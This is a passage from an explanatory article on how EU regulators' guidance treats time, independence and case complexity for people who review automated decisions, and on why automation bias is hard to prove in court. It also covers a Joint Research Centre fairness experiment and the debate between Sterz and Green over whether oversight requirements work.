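European regulators have published more detailed advice on working conditions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, issued the report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in 2025 and the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* in May 2026. The Dutch Data Protection Authority released *Meaningful Human Intervention* as a consultation draft in March 2025. The table uses this draft, but the authority published the final version that July, according to Digital Policy Alert's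 *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

| Guidance | Time | Colleagues | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDPS report | Enough time for the type of decision | A second person checks critical decisions | Expert reviewers; the system hands over unclear cases |
| EDPS checklist | A maximum workload per shift and no other tasks during oversight | More than one independent reviewer for high-impact decisions; escalation | Qualified reviewers, plain-language reasons and confidence scores |
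| Dutch Data Protection Authority draft | Enough time, but no fixed amount | Reviewers can help one another or decide as a team | Specialists work together; reviewers can seek missing information |
| AEPD method | Enough time for each decision | More than one supervisor in some cases | Relevant training and access to all the information that matters |

The EDPS states that its report offers no legal interpretation and that its checklist is not a formal test of compliance. Ignoring the advice doesn't in itself break the law, but a regulator could consider the same points when deciding whether a review was meaningful.

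The AEPD gives the clearest example of too little time. A person reviewing 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day would need to read 21 pages a minute. The Dutch authority suggests measuring, before a system goes into use, how long reviewers need. That makes more sense than a universal minimum, because some checks take much longer than others.

The checklist's maximum workload is the most concrete limit, but reviewers can still run short of time if it only counts cases. In the staffing example, 140 cases took 448 minutes when 28 of them were complex, but would take 602 minutes if 42 were. A quota should therefore give complex cases more weight.

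The EDPS report distinguishes between having one person review a colleague's decision and having both judge the case without knowing what the other decided. Under the checklist, reviewers should be independent when a decision has legal effects or a high impact. The breast screening experiment described earlier supports this, since second readers who saw the first reader's marks missed most of the cancers that the first reader had missed.

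Two reviewers can be independent of each other and still both defer to the system. The checklist doesn't require them to judge the case before seeing the recommendation, although the EDPS report suggests this for tasks that aren't urgent. The checklist calls for organisations to document how they break ties. Some of the groups predicting reoffending used the system to break ties, but organisations should rule this out because a reviewer who alone disagreed with the system would always be overruled.

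Complex cases receive the least coverage in the guidance. It concentrates on the reviewer's expertise and on explanations, although the EDPS report acknowledges that explanations can increase over-reliance. The most useful suggestion is that a welfare system should alert a person when, for example, income records conflict with an applicant's declaration. This depends on the system detecting that the case is unusual, and the EDPS report warns that systems often can't assess their own limits reliably.

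### Proving automation bias

Even a clear duty to prevent automation bias would be hard to enforce. Under the AI Act, providers and deployers who breach their oversight duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies. But Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single wrong approval rarely proves automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the system.

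The prescribing experiment shows how much this could matter in court. Among students working on simple cases, 46% missed an unsafe medicine when they had no alerts, and 79% missed it when the system failed to warn them. If the failure didn't help anyone avoid the mistake, about 46 of every 79 students who missed the medicine when the system failed would also have missed it without alerts. A court asking whether the system more likely than not caused a particular student's mistake would therefore have to answer no for the typical student.

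An investigator could more easily prove that a false alarm caused a mistake. Without alerts, only 3% of students left out a safe medicine, compared with 69% after a false alarm, so the alarm probably caused about 66 of every 69 such mistakes. An investigator can't make either calculation without knowing how reviewers perform on their own, and few organisations collect that information.

Laux and Ruschemeier say that recreating the working conditions in an experiment would usually cost too much and take too long. They expect courts to rely instead on experts, who could examine what reviewers knew about the bias and how quickly they approved each case.

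People sometimes can't agree on whether a recommendation was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a system that selects job applicants for interview. The provider's fairness standard requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and fails the standard. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and a court would apply discrimination law rather than the provider's standard. So a reviewer who accepted the selection might have made a mistake by one standard but not by another.

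### The Joint Research Centre experiment

Gaudeul and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether reviewers correct unfair systems. Their 2025 study involved 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions. According to the EDPS report, some received recommendations from an AI system and others did not. The researchers used two systems, only one of which they had designed to reduce bias.

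Participants did not follow the fair recommendations more often than the unfair ones. Because they did little to filter out unfair recommendations, an employer would do better to choose a fairer system than to rely on reviewers to correct a less fair one. In interviews and workshops, the researchers also found that employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

The experiment did not test time pressure, access to a colleague or case complexity. It measured whether reviewers could tell fair recommendations from unfair ones, which is different from noticing factual mistakes. A reviewer who sees one applicant at a time may find each recommendation reasonable even if the system disadvantages women overall. More time for each file might not reveal this pattern, but statistics covering hundreds of decisions could.

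### Whether oversight requirements work

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when human oversight fails. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that oversight can work under certain conditions. As the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) summarises them, reviewers must have a way to intervene, the information they need to judge the system's decisions, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit their role. Time pressure, colleagues and case complexity are not among these conditions but affect several of them. For example, a hurried reviewer may have access to a file but no time to read it.

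In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot do what most of these policies expect. He argues that requiring a human reviewer can legitimise a flawed system by making the government appear to have dealt with the risk, and that it makes front-line staff easier to blame. The Dutch authority reports a similar concern, raised at a 2024 event where Green spoke, that human intervention can become a superficial fix for a process that is already broken.

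Both sides could cite Robodebt, a system that Australia used between 2016 and 2019 to recover supposed welfare overpayments. According to the EDPS report, staff were formally responsible for reviewing debt notices, but many processed them without a proper review because performance targets rewarded volume. Sterz and colleagues could argue that the reviewers lacked the intentions that effective oversight requires, and Green could argue that their formal role helped a harmful system look acceptable.

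Green's criticism is strongest when the organisation that benefits from fast approvals also decides whether reviewers have suitable conditions. A rule requiring "sufficient time" changes little if nobody outside the organisation checks how much time reviewers get. But the evidence doesn't show that people are generally incapable of oversight. Call screeners in Allegheny County, who worked in favourable conditions, investigated many reports whose risk scores were wrongly low.

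The argument about conditions has a different weakness, which is that its defenders can always blame a failure of oversight on some missing condition. To test it, they have to specify beforehand how much time, information and independence reviewers need, and then measure whether reviewers who have all three catch more errors without rejecting more correct recommendations.

Green's own proposal would similarly require a government agency to justify its use of an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works before using it. The public could then review the case. The EDPS report describes a related proposal by Laux, under which organisations would publish the results of tests of their oversight. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires organisations to publish how many wrong recommendations their reviewers catch.
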